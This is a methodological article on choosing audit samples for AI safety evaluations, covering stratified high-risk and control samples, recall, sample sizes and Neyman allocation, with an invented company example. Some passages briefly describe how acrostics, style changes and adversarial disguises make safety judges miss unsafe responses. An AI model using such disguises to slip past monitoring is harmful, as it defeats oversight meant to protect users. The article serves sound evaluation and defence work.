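# Sampling to test whether a safety evaluation is misleadingly clean or only confirms known failures

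## What an audit sample is for, and the two ways it can mislead

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves on inputs chosen to bring out bad behaviour. The system should refuse inputs that ask for something harmful and help with harmless ones that look alarming. A large evaluation produces thousands of results, and software scores nearly all of them. An *audit* is a second, more careful review of a sample of those results, usually by people, to check the evaluation's labels and conclusions. How much an audit can establish depends on how the auditors choose the sample, and a poor choice can leave them confident in a wrong conclusion.

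### From runs to a failure rate

In each run, the evaluators give the system an input. The system answers or, if it is an agent with access to tools, takes a series of actions. A *judge*, the program or model that does the scoring, then labels the run. The input, the system's answer or actions, and the label make up one *record*. A record might contain a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house, the system's refusal, and the label "pass".

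Once responses are labeled, calculating a failure rate takes only counting. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the judge gave each response one of several labels. The label for a safe and coherent response counted as 0 and every other label as 1, and the failure rate was the mean. Six failures in 200 records would give a rate of 3%.

That number depends on more than the system being tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the attacker and aims that the testers assume) and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, give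 a measured example, though not from a safety evaluation. They fed some wrong calculator results to agents doing arithmetic and used a detector to label whether each wrong value had affected the later work. For one model, the detector labelled 56 of 155 such events "inconclusive". After the researchers improved the detector and scored the same runs again, 6 were inconclusive.

Some errors are found only when a person reads the record. For *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), researchers reviewed the stored execution records of agent-security runs labelled as successful or attempted attacks. They reclassified 58 of these as harmless actions that the agent had authority to take, which left three verified transfers of protected data and one attempted hijack. Running the same judge again would not have helped, because a consistent judge would make the same mistakes.

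Few teams have time to read every record. At five minutes each, 12,000 records take 1,000 hours. Published audits tend to be small. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), a study of a cybersecurity benchmark's task materials, reviewers re-checked 90 of 1,400 labels. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked three judges of agent behaviour on ten runs each. That person wrongly passed some file edits that the written scoring rules counted as the behaviour being judged, and the researchers kept the judge's verdict.

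A small sample can describe a large evaluation if its records are chosen at random, but many audits choose records for other reasons. For example, the 240 responses that two raters labelled for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately over-represent cases on which automatic judges disagreed. They are useful for studying how judges err, but the paper warns that the share of harmful responses among them does not estimate how often attacks succeed. An audit can avoid this problem by dividing the evaluation into groups, sampling some groups more heavily if there is reason to, and choosing records at random within each group.

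### The running example

In an invented example, a company's evaluation of an assistant produces 12,000 records across three *deployments*. A deployment is a model version together with its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), tools and serving setup. Deployment A runs the company's current model with a short system prompt, B runs a newer model with the same prompt, and C gives that newer model a web-search tool.

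The company also deliberately varies the test setting, and each setting is called a *condition*. The two conditions here are plain prompts and adversarial prompts, which disguise a request, for example as role-play. The test items fall into two *expected-answer classes*, groups of items that share the response counted as correct. A failure is harmful help in the "should refuse" class and a needless refusal in the "should help" class. Published test sets cover both classes. Kaur notes, for example, that XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that measure over-refusal.

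A *cell* is one combination of deployment, condition and expected-answer class, for instance deployment B with adversarial prompts that it should refuse. Three deployments, two conditions and two classes give 12 cells of 1,000 records each.

Auditors need records from every cell because failure rates can differ greatly between them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 9,415 Chinese-language queries to four model deployments and collected 37,660 records. Depending on the model, 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to the plain queries were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% for adversarial versions. An audit that drew mostly on the plain queries would have given readers little information about responses to the adversarial ones, which were unsafe far more often.

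The company's safety team keeps a list of *known failure modes*, types of failure described before the audit began. One entry might be a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful instructions. The team uses this list to write a risk rule, which it finalizes before anyone reviews a record. The rule marks the 50 records in each cell that show the most warning signs.

A *stratum* is a group of records that auditors sample separately. A *high-risk stratum* consists of the records that the rule marks as more likely to contain failures, such as the 50 marked records in the deployment B cell above. A *control stratum* consists of the records that the rule did not mark, such as the other 950 in that cell. Auditors sample the control stratum at random within a cell.

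| | Records per cell | Records in all 12 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the risk rule | 50 | 600 |
| Unmarked | 950 | 11,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 12,000 |

### Two suspicions as testable hypotheses

Whatever failure rate the judge's labels produce, a sceptic may suspect that the evaluation is misleadingly clean because the judge passes some real failures. This hypothesis predicts that careful reviewers who read a random sample of passed records will find failures at a rate above a limit the team set beforehand. A rate clearly below that limit, in a large enough sample drawn from every cell, would count against the hypothesis, provided the reviewers would have recognised any failures in the sample.

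Research on judges gives grounds for this suspicion. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing just the style of responses could raise a judge's false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses it labels safe, by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. When they altered responses to fool the judges, some judges labeled every harmful one safe. Yang and colleagues found that acrostics, in which set positions in successive lines spell out a text, lowered the share of unsafe responses caught by each of the seven judges they tested. Agreement among several judges is therefore less reassuring than it may seem, because the same disguise can make all of them miss more unsafe responses.

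The sceptic may also suspect a *confirming audit*, in which reviewers find failures only where the selection rule sent them. Because the team built the rule from known failure modes, reviewers find those modes again. If the sceptic is right, the unmarked records contain failures at a rate that matters, including some types missing from the list of known modes. Finding almost no failures in a sufficiently large control sample from every cell would weaken this hypothesis.

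*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) gives an example of such a test, although it was used to pick out mental-health conversations from a larger collection, not to audit safety. After a model screened the collection, three clinicians reviewed the conversations it had picked or rated borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. If more than 5% of the rejected conversations were each accepted by a majority of the clinicians, the protocol required another search, with new criteria based on what the screen had missed.

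Both suspicions can be true of the same evaluation. This can happen when the same people write the judge's instructions and the risk rule, and work from the same list of failures. If a type of failure isn't on that list, the judge may label the record as passing and the risk rule may leave it unmarked, so nobody reads it.

### Why marked records alone can test neither

Suppose that the auditors read all 600 marked records and nothing else. They can work out the rule's *precision*, the share of marked records that contain a failure. They cannot work out its *recall*, the share of all failures that the rule marked. Write *f* for the number of failures among the marked records and *u* for the number among the unmarked ones:

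precision = *f* / 600

recall = *f* / (*f* + *u*)

The review gives *f* but puts no limit on *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 11,400. If one in a hundred unmarked records contained a failure, *u* would be 114, and the auditors would have the same findings as if *u* were zero. A clean result, meaning no failures found in the reviewed sample, would also put no limit on *u*.

The sample also does little to settle whether the evaluation is misleadingly clean. If the auditors found failures among the 600 records that the judge had passed, they would know that the judge makes such errors, but not how often it makes them in the other 95% of the records. If they found none, they still could not rule out such errors in those other records.

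Researchers sometimes accept this gap to save effort. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, used human labels for 6,642 responses, all of which one judge had already classed as harmful. The paper calls labelling the responses that judge had passed "prohibitively inefficient", because most attacks fail and labellers would spend the budget confirming refusals. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, about 22%. These labels are good evidence of false alarms, and the researchers use the judge's precision to scale reported attack success down. The labels cannot support an upward correction for harmful responses that the judge had passed. Labelling only the flagged responses makes sense if the aim is to collect failures. To measure what the judge missed, it is worth reading a random sample of the passed responses, even if almost all of them turn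 out to be refusals.

The number of missed cases can be large. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested the security of coding agents and scored their final messages himself. At first he saw only the messages that a text-matching rule had flagged. A wider search later showed that the rule had flagged only 7 of the 28 messages in which an agent asked for confirmation, and 16 of the 27 in which an agent reported a malicious instruction planted in its materials. These are desirable behaviours, so here the missed messages made the agents look worse than they were. The totals of 28 and 27 may still be too low, because another text-matching screen selected the extra messages and nobody read the ones it left out.

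Reading a random sample of unflagged cases lets reviewers estimate how many failures a detector misses. Adeniji and colleagues did this for a detector of silent corrections, events in which an agent replaces a wrong calculator value without re-running the calculation or mentioning the error. Two annotators, who could not see the flags, judged 30 of the 1,020 flagged events and 30 of the 2,148 others. The detector's precision was 87% by one annotator's labels and 75% by the other's, but its estimated recall was only 50% and 71%, respectively. The samples are small, and the annotators often disagreed. Most of the misses behind the 50% figure also involve a type of case that the detector's definition excludes, and without those the estimate rises to 83%. Even so, reviewing only flagged events would have given the precision figures but no estimate of recall.

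Control samples can show that a rule works as well as where it fails. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had experts look for faulty reference answers in a database-query benchmark, again outside safety. The experts found faults in 54.8% of the 73 questions that an AI review had flagged, and in 20.0% of 40 questions drawn at random from those the AI had examined but not flagged. Flagged questions were therefore more likely to be faulty, but the AI review also missed many faulty ones, and the 73 flagged questions alone could not have shown either.

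### The order of the work

To test both hypotheses, an audit needs marked and unmarked records from all 12 cells. The auditors choose the strata before any review, because a rule they adjust afterwards will fit the failures they have already seen. They then decide how many records to review in each stratum, and reviewers read the sampled records without seeing the marks or the judge's labels. The auditors weight each reviewed record by the number of records it represents. Otherwise, if they had reviewed one in two marked records but only one in twenty unmarked records, a plain average would give the marked records far too much influence. They then compare the high-risk strata with the control strata, and finally interpret the findings, taking into account the size of each sample and the reviewers' ability to recognise a failure.

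## Choosing the high-risk and control strata

Auditors first fix the *frame*, the list of records from which they will draw the sample. In the running example, the frame is all 12,000 records. Before selecting any, the auditors save a copy of the list with each record's deployment, condition, expected-answer class and label. Their conclusions will apply only to the records on that list.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the automatic judges in *EvoCowork*, which tests AI agents on office tasks rather than safety, against human raters. Before sampling, they fixed the sampling frame at 1,440 outputs from the six configurations that had finished by then. The paper reports scores for eight configurations, so the audit gives no direct evidence about the judges' accuracy on the other two. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* also used a restricted frame. Its reviewers re-checked labels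 only from the 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of review by language models had agreed. The frame excluded another 107 tasks, where experts had settled a disagreement, and the paper warns that the error rate it found does not bound the error rate of the full audit.

The auditors then write down the risk rule in enough detail that someone else could apply it to the frame and mark the same records. They state which parts of a record the rule uses, how it scores warning signs, how many records it marks and how it breaks ties. If the rule must mark 50 records in a cell where 48 show three or more warning signs and ten others show two, it needs a way to pick two of those ten, such as a random draw with a recorded seed.

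Marking 50 records in every cell guarantees that each cell has both marked and unmarked records, but in a cell with few warning signs, the fiftieth record may show hardly any. The team could instead mark every record with at least three signs. A mark would then mean the same thing in every cell, but one cell might have no marked records and another almost no unmarked ones. Either method can work if the team chooses it before the review and reports how many marked records each cell contains.

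A poor rule for choosing strata wastes effort but does not bias the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about audits that use a model's stated confidence only to divide its answers into groups. The estimate is valid because the auditors sample at random within each group and weight each group by its share of the whole. If records were marked by coin toss, the estimate of the failure rate could still be valid, but reading extra records in the marked strata would gain nothing.

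### Likely failures and severe failures

A risk rule can target the records most likely to contain a failure or those in which a failure would do the most damage, and these may be different records. In the Chinese benchmark of Yang and colleagues, adversarial queries about illegal activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe responses among seven risk categories (18.27%), but the highest share of responses that were both unsafe and of medium or high practical use to someone intending harm (13.28%). For the category "Other", the figures were 23.59% and 11.33%. A rule aimed at frequent failures would therefore prioritize "Other" over illegal activities, while a rule aimed at severe failures would do the opposite.

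The rule in the running example counts warning signs, so it targets likely failures. If the company also wants to cover severe failures, for instance by marking every request about poisons, it should record a second mark instead of adding points to the same score. The poison requests might contain fewer failures than the control records, but the second mark would still serve its purpose of covering severe failures. If the records with the first mark contained fewer failures than the controls, that would suggest that the warning signs do not work. With a combined score, the auditors could not tell whether a low failure rate came from ineffective warning signs or from the poison requests. Some records will carry both marks, so the auditors put these in a separate stratum to keep each record in exactly one.

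Auditors may also want to target records where a labelling mistake would change the result most. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, failure rates are particularly sensitive to the boundary between "safe and coherent" responses and "non-refusals", because only "safe and coherent" responses count as successes. The paper recommends an audit that over-samples borderline cases between the two. The researchers had separately reviewed 100 randomly sampled outputs across models and categories. A targeted audit tests one boundary closely but cannot replace the random sample as a general test of the labels.

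### Drawing the controls

Once the rule is final, a program applies it to the whole frame and stores the marks where reviewers cannot see them. The auditors divide the unmarked records by deployment, condition and expected-answer class. This gives 12 control strata of 950 records each, alongside 12 high-risk strata of 50 each. The auditors then check that the 24 sizes add up to 12,000, because a shortfall would mean that some records belong to no stratum and could never be sampled.

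A program then draws records at random within each stratum. The CyberGym researchers sorted the tasks in each stratum by ID number and sampled without replacement, using a published random seed. Anyone with the same list and software can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody replaced an inconvenient record.

The auditors draw separately from each cell because a single draw from all 11,400 unmarked records would leave the cell counts to chance. A single draw of 240 would average 20 per cell, but one cell could easily receive 13 and another 27. If the cells differed in size, the smallest might receive none. The auditors decide separately how many records each stratum needs, and that decision does not change the strata.

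The same test item usually appears under several deployments, so an ambiguous item could enter the sample more than once and count as several separate problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues limited this by sampling at most two outputs per task.

### What each dimension can expose

A deployment can have a fault that has little to do with how the model responds to harmful requests. A tool may return errors, or the parser, the code that extracts the final answer from the raw output, may cut the answer short. Suppose the parser for deployment C keeps only the text before the first web search. The judge receives only "Let me look that up" and passes the record, although harmful instructions followed the search. Reviewers who read control records only from deployments A and B would miss this fault. Reviewers of C would need the raw output to find it, because the shortened text looks harmless.

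Such faults can depend on the particular combination of model and *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each model in several harnesses. With GLM 5.3, a required file was missing or empty in 11.7% of tasks under Claude Code and in 56.3% under OpenHands. With Sonnet 5, however, OpenHands had the lowest rate of the four harnesses, 10.4%. An average score can also hide a fault. One revised harness scored slightly higher on average than the original, even though it crashed in 31 of 120 final attempts during a completion check that the revision had added.

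A condition that evaluators expect to change behaviour can fail to take effect. If a template error sent the plain prompt in place of the disguised one, the adversarial cells would repeat the plain results and the system would seem to resist the attack. A reviewer who opened a few of those records would see that the prompts were not disguised. Unwanted settings can also leak into a run. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had not isolated their early runs from the user's global settings in *When Safe Skills Collide*, a study of add-ons for coding agents. They repeated part of the experiment in a fresh profile and used a probe to confirm that no such settings had loaded.

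One condition may also combine groups of queries that produce very different results. The adversarial queries in the Chinese benchmark use 21 methods of disguise. By the paper's counts, about 6% of responses were unsafe when the prompt forbade refusal phrases, compared with 91% when it hid the answer in an acrostic. If the "adversarial" condition in the running example mixed methods this different, the auditors would do better to treat each method as its own condition.

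The expected-answer class exposes systems that look safe because they do nothing. Suppose that deployment C returns an empty output whenever its search tool times out, and that the judge counts an empty output as a refusal because it contains no harmful help. When the tool works, the system gives harmful help on 100 of the 1,000 "should refuse" records in a cell and needlessly refuses 50 of the 1,000 "should help" records. If the time-outs strike at random, the judge would report these failures:

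| Failures per 1,000 records | No outputs empty | 30% of outputs empty | All outputs empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should refuse": harmful help | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| "Should help": needless refusal | 50 | 335 | 1,000 |

The more often the tool breaks, the safer the system looks on items it should refuse, and if every output is empty, it gets a perfect score. Reviewers of those records might not object, because the scoring rule counts a blank response to a harmful request as correct. The "should help" items expose the fault because a blank response to a harmless request is a failure.

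Yang and colleagues applied this scoring rule when they labelled three empty responses as safe refusals because they gave no harmful assistance. Three in 37,660 records make no difference to the results, but under the same rule a model that returned only empty responses would have had an unsafe-response rate of zero. The benchmark has no set of harmless queries that would reveal this problem, so Yang and colleagues say that it cannot measure needless refusal of ordinary requests.

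Adding "should help" items solves the problem only if the judge fails empty outputs on those items. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each task's judge an empty output folder, which should have scored zero. Fifteen of the 60 spreadsheet judges and seven of the 60 document judges gave partial credit. All 240 judges had given full marks to the reference solutions, so testing only good outputs would have missed the defect.

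Missing outputs can also make a system look more accurate. Among the eleven configurations in that study, GLM 5.3 with the OpenCode harness had the lowest rate of factual and calculation errors, at 15.4% of tasks. But it also failed to deliver a required file in 55.2% of tasks, which left fewer files that could contain errors.

### How published audits drew their strata

The most fully crossed example, *DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), comes from outside safety. It tested five AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design. Each program describes a part, such as a bracket, and the test changes the part's dimensions to see whether the design still works. To audit the automatic judge, the researchers formed a stratum for every combination of the five systems, four edit types and two judge's labels, which gave 40 strata. They took 20 records from each stratum, or all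 available if there were fewer. The total was 800, so every stratum had at least 20. Two experts labelled the records without knowing the system or the judge's label.

Half of these strata consisted of records that the judge had passed, so the experts could find failures it had missed. Misses were its main error. For four of the five systems, it raised no false alarms in the sample, but for the system that failed most often, it caught only an estimated 92.4% of failures. An audit of flagged records alone would have found no errors by the judge on that system.

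Liu, Chen and colleagues formed strata from the automatic score. They drew 240 outputs, 60 for each of four kinds of office work, with equal numbers from four levels of difficulty. Within each level they sorted outputs into four score bands: exactly zero, above 0 to 33, above 33 to 67, and above 67 to 100. They took at least two outputs from every non-empty band and allocated the rest in proportion to the bands' sizes. They kept outputs that scored zero in the sampling frame even when the files were missing, because a judge's error matters most there. Some spreadsheet judges give negative scores, which fit none of the four bands as described. Checking that the stratum sizes add up to the total number of outputs is a quick way to catch a gap like this.

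For the Chinese safety benchmark, Yang and colleagues had three language models label every record and based the strata on how far the labels agreed. Experts inspected a random 20% of the records where all three models agreed, 40% of those where two agreed, and 80% of those where all three labels differed. In every inspected record, the experts' label replaced the models'. Inspection rates were highest where errors seemed likely, and the random 20% served as a control sample that could reveal mistakes shared by all three models, which inspecting only the disputed records would have missed.

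The control sample does not remove those shared mistakes, because the unanimous records that nobody inspected keep the models' label. If the experts recognise such mistakes in the inspected 20%, they can estimate how common they are in the rest, but they cannot tell which of the other labels are wrong. The paper acknowledges that systematic errors shared by the models may remain.

Wang and colleagues sampled only flagged cases. They studied "skills", add-ons that give a coding agent new abilities, and asked whether two skills that are safe separately become risky together. A scanner checked 211,575 pairs for ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. The researchers drew 200 cases from the flagged pairs, 20 for each combination. They weighted a human reviewer's verdicts by how common each combination was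 and estimated that 18.2% of the scanner's matches were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The reviewer saw two language models' verdicts before deciding, which the paper lists as a possible source of bias.

This design can estimate the scanner's precision, which the paper's main claim depends on, but not how many risky pairs the scanner missed, because nobody reviewed any of the 164,500 unflagged pairs. The paper still describes the scanner as having "very high recall" and calls the 22.25% a ceiling. The audit did not test either claim, though both may be right, since the scanner reacts even to a passing mention of an ability in a skill's documentation.

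A limited search found no published safety audit that samples from every combination of deployment, condition and expected-answer class. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for AI models that take audio input, comes close. Annotators labelled 500 responses from five models, with and without the defence, and could not see the model, the condition or the judge's label. They judged 43 responses safe that the judge had called unsafe, and 3 unsafe that it had called safe. The sample could reveal both kinds of error because it included responses that the judge had passed. The description of the sample lists the models, conditions and attacks covered but mentions no division by expected answer. The Chinese benchmark covers four deployments and many conditions but has no "should help" class. The case for crossing all three dimensions therefore rests on the reasons given above, and no published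 result yet shows how much doing so adds.

### Choices that spoil the strata

Changing the rule after seeing results can make any rule look good. Suppose reviewers find six failures among the control records, all in very long responses. Someone adds "very long response" to the rule and reapplies it to the frame. All six failures move into the high-risk strata, and the rule appears to have caught everything. The new rule may well be better, but the team needs fresh records to test it. The team should report the audit's findings using the original rule's strata.

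The same discipline applies to any standard that the auditors set in advance. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) checked 40 of its test cases against criteria fixed before the rater gave any answers. One criterion required at least 90% of cases to be unambiguous, but only 70% were. The paper reported the failure, traced it to a question that mixed two judgements, and separated them in a follow-up of 20 cases, again fixing the criterion first. Only one person did the rating, so the check is modest, but readers can see which standard the material failed.

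Auditors can still use early findings to decide where to read next, as long as the strata stay fixed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited labels that an AI model had assigned to LinkedIn data. In a first wave of 350 records, reviewers found 62 cases that the model had missed and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. The researchers estimated that misses caused 91% of the resulting bias, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%, and their procedure directed the second wave to unflagged records. This changed how many records they would read in each group, but not how the groups were defined.

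Crashed runs leave no answer to read, but dropping them from the frame can hide a fault. In the empty-output example with 30% of outputs blank, removing the blanks would leave 70 failures in 700 "should refuse" records (10%) and 35 in 700 "should help" records (5%). These are the rates of a working system, so the audit would miss the fault. Yang, Xie and colleagues avoid this by counting all 16 planned edits as failures if a system's program fails to build. If their own testing equipment fails, they retry at most once and record any remaining error separately, without counting it against the system.

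On the adversarial part of the Chinese benchmark, one of the seven judges tested produced 625 outputs that the researchers could not convert into a label, and they left these out of its accuracy figures. Auditors who find such records in a safety evaluation should put them in a separate stratum, because whatever made the judge fail may be related to what the system did.

Auditors sometimes merge cells because one of them is small. If a cell of 40 records is merged with one of 960, a random sample of 50 will contain about two records from the smaller cell, so the result will mostly reflect the larger one. In the Chinese benchmark, plain queries make up only about 6% of the records. The model Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe responses to 1.86% of them, but its combined rate was 28.43%. Auditors can avoid merging small cells by using Yang, Xie and colleagues' rule of taking 20 records from each cell, or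 all available records if there are fewer. If the team must merge cells, it should do so before the review and avoid drawing conclusions about them separately.

Choosing controls by hand causes a less visible problem: a person asked for typical unmarked records will tend to pick short, clear ones, and nobody can say how many other records each of them represents. Taking the first 20 records in each file is no better if the file is sorted by topic. Hand-picked cases are useful as illustrations, and Liu, Chen and colleagues label theirs as illustrations, not as estimates of how often failures occur. A control sample has to support that kind of estimate, so its records must be chosen at random, as the 40 unflagged questions in the database-query audit were.

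## Deciding how many records to review in each stratum

How many records auditors should read depends on their goal, which may be to find out whether a type of failure occurs at all, to estimate how often the system fails, or to compare marked records with unmarked ones. In the running example, the safety team has time for 660 reviews, which take 55 hours at five minutes each. It assigns 300 to the high-risk strata (25 per cell) and 360 to the control strata (30 per cell).

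### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Suppose that a share *p* of the records in a stratum contain a failure. A record drawn at random contains none with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, the probability that none of *n* records contains a failure is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one failure is the remainder:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

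To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in a stratum with failure rate *p*, auditors need to review the smallest number of records *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That is 59 records at a failure rate of 5%, 149 at 2% and 299 at 1%, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles the number of records needed.

| Failure rate | Records for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
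|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

The 50%, 90% and 99% figures for the last three rates come from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In these audits, independent auditors question an AI company's researchers, rather than reviewing records, to check that they understand work done largely by AI. The aim is to catch a widespread loss of understanding, so a failure rate of 25% is a reasonable target. At that rate, 17 audits a quarter would find at least one failure 99% of the time. The chance falls to 58% if the failure rate is 5%, and to 16% if it is 1%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend using warning signs to choose audits when failures are rarer, while keeping some audits random so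 that the results can show trends.

The formula assumes that auditors choose records at random. If they skip long records and failures are more common in long ones, the failure rate among the remaining records is lower than *p*, so the true chance of detection is lower than the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances for the next. Sampling without replacement breaks this assumption, but it gives auditors a better chance of finding a failure than the formula predicts, because each clean record they remove leaves the failures more concentrated in the rest. If three of the 50 marked records in a cell contain failures, a sample of 25 will include at least one of them 88% of the time, compared with 79% by the formula. The difference is smaller in a large stratum. If 19 of the 950 unmarked records in a cell contain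 failures (2%), auditors need 138 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one by the exact calculation, compared with 149 by the formula.

Both calculations count a failure as seen if its record is in the sample, which is only true if the reviewers recognise it.

### What pooling cells gains and hides

If a team reviews 30 controls in a cell with a 2% failure rate, the chance that it sees no failures and misses the problem is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

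A clean pooled sample is good evidence against a problem that affects every stratum, but weak evidence against one confined to a single stratum. If all 12 control strata have a failure rate of 2%, the chance that all 360 controls are clean is less than 0.1%. If only one stratum has that failure rate and the others have no failures, only its 30 controls can include a failure, and the chance that all 30 are clean is 55%.

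Pooling can also make a local problem look negligible. One failure in 360 controls is a rate of 0.28%, but if the cell it came from has only 30 controls, the rate in that cell is 3.3%. One failure is too little to estimate either rate well, but the higher rate would give the team a reason to read more records from that cell.

Some faults affect several cells, and the team can pool the controls from just those cells. A faulty search tool could affect all four of deployment C's cells, which together have 120 controls. If it causes failures in 2% of their unmarked records, the team has a 91% chance of seeing at least one. A problem with the adversarial prompts would affect six cells with 180 controls, and at the same failure rate the chance would be 97%. These groupings follow from how the evaluation was built, so the team can list them before the review and report a result for each.

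To have a 95% chance of catching a 2% failure rate in a stratum's controls, the team would need to review 149 controls per stratum, or 1,788 in total, which would take 149 hours for the controls alone. With 30 per stratum, the team has a 95% chance of catching only problems that affect about 10% or more of the stratum's unmarked records. This is enough to catch a parser that cuts off one answer in ten, but not to reliably catch a rare lapse in the model's behaviour.

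### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

If the aim is to estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible, the standard method is *Neyman allocation*. It allocates reviews to each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which measures how much its records differ. When each record either contains a failure or does not, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion of records in the stratum that contain failures. This is largest when half the records contain failures, and zero when all or none do, in which case reading more than one record would add no information.

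To apply the rule, the team has to guess the failure rates. Suppose it guesses 30% for marked records and 1.7% for unmarked ones, and treats each group as a single stratum:

- High-risk: 600 × √(0.30 × 0.70) = 600 × 0.458 ≈ 275
- Control: 11,400 × √(0.017 × 0.983) = 11,400 × 0.129 ≈ 1,474

The high-risk stratum's share is 275 out of 1,749, or about 16%, so it gets about 104 of the 660 reviews and the controls get about 556. The controls get more, even though few of them contain failures, because there are 19 times as many of them, so a small error in their estimated failure rate has a large effect on the total.

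The table compares this allocation with other ways of using 660 reviews. It assumes the guesses are right, which would make the true overall failure rate 3.1%. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one.

| Division of reviews | High-risk | Control | Failures reviewers would expect to read | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
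| In proportion to size | 33 | 627 | 21 | 0.61 |
| Neyman allocation | 104 | 556 | 41 | 0.55 |
| The team's choice | 300 | 360 | 96 | 0.64 |
| All marked records first | 600 | 60 | 181 | 1.58 |

A team that wants examples of failures to study or fix should read all the marked records first. It would find over four times as many failures as with Neyman allocation, but with only five controls per cell, it would miss a 2% failure rate in one cell about 90% of the time. If the team mainly wanted to compare the failure rates of marked and unmarked records, it would allocate reviews in proportion to each stratum's standard deviation, regardless of its size. That gives about 515 marked and 145 unmarked records.

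The team in the example wants both to find failures and to get a precise estimate. With its allocation, it finds more than twice as many failures as it would with Neyman allocation, and the standard error rises only from 0.55 to 0.64 points. The drawback is that each control cell gets 30 reviews instead of the roughly 46 it would get under Neyman allocation.

Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that nobody knows before the audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calls the version with known values an "oracle" that auditors cannot carry out, because the values depend on labels they have yet to collect. A reasonable guess may be enough. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimated the standard deviations from how much a stand-in model's answers varied in meaning. The average squared error was roughly 84% of that from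 uniform random sampling, close to the result with the true standard deviations.

A guess of zero is more dangerous, because Neyman allocation assigns no reviews to a stratum whose estimated standard deviation is zero. If the team is sure that the unmarked records contain no failures, the audit would read only marked records and could never correct the guess if it was wrong. A small pilot sample can cause the same problem. If 1.7% of a control stratum's records contain failures, a pilot of 30 records finds none about 60% of the time. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting the allocation as results arrive, warns of the opposite mistake, in which a rule based on early estimates can assign too many reviews to strata whose first few results happened to vary widely.

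A minimum number of reviews per stratum guards against this. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) requires at least two human labels in every stratum. Two labels are enough to calculate a standard deviation, but if 2% of a stratum's records are failures, two reviews have only a 4% chance of finding one. A safety team should instead decide what failure rate it is unwilling to miss in any one stratum, then use the detection table to set the minimum.

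The most precise estimate may also be a poor basis for a decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds that when labels are used to decide whether to accept a new version of a model, Neyman allocation can assign few labels to the prompts that most limit how fast evidence for the decision builds up. In one example, it labels such a prompt about a sixth as often as another. In a safety audit, it might similarly neglect a cell with few but very severe failures, because the standard deviation reflects how often failures occur, not how much harm they do.

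### Small groups in a large random sample

A large audit may still contain too few records from a small subgroup. Mahato and Dhungana (2026) simulated this problem in *ProxyGuard*, though for tests of whether one dataset can stand in for another, not for safety evaluations. In the simulation, a subgroup made up 2% of the records and had a 4% failure rate, and the audit had to confirm that this rate was below a 10% limit. They ran each audit 5,000 times with six candidate datasets, correcting for the number of tests.

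| Records in the audit | Subgroup records, random sample (average) | Limit confirmed | Subgroup records, stratified sample | Limit confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0% | 250 | 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0% | 500 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 9.0% | 1,000 | 100% |

The random audits failed because they had too few subgroup records for any result to be convincing. Even a subgroup with a true failure rate of 10% would show no failures in 20 records 12% of the time. The stratified audits succeeded while still applying a strict standard, wrongly confirming at least one of the six candidates in at most 4.9% of simulations when the true rate was exactly 10%.

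The stratified figures don't include the work of finding the subgroup's records. Mahato and Dhungana note that collecting 500 of them might mean screening about 25,000 records. The running example needs no screening because every record already has a stratum. Screening would take a lot of work for a group that people can identify only by reading, such as conversations in which the user is probably a child.

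### More prompts or more runs

An AI system may refuse a request once and comply the next time, because most systems choose their words partly at random. Evaluators can therefore add records either by testing more prompts or by running the same prompts again.

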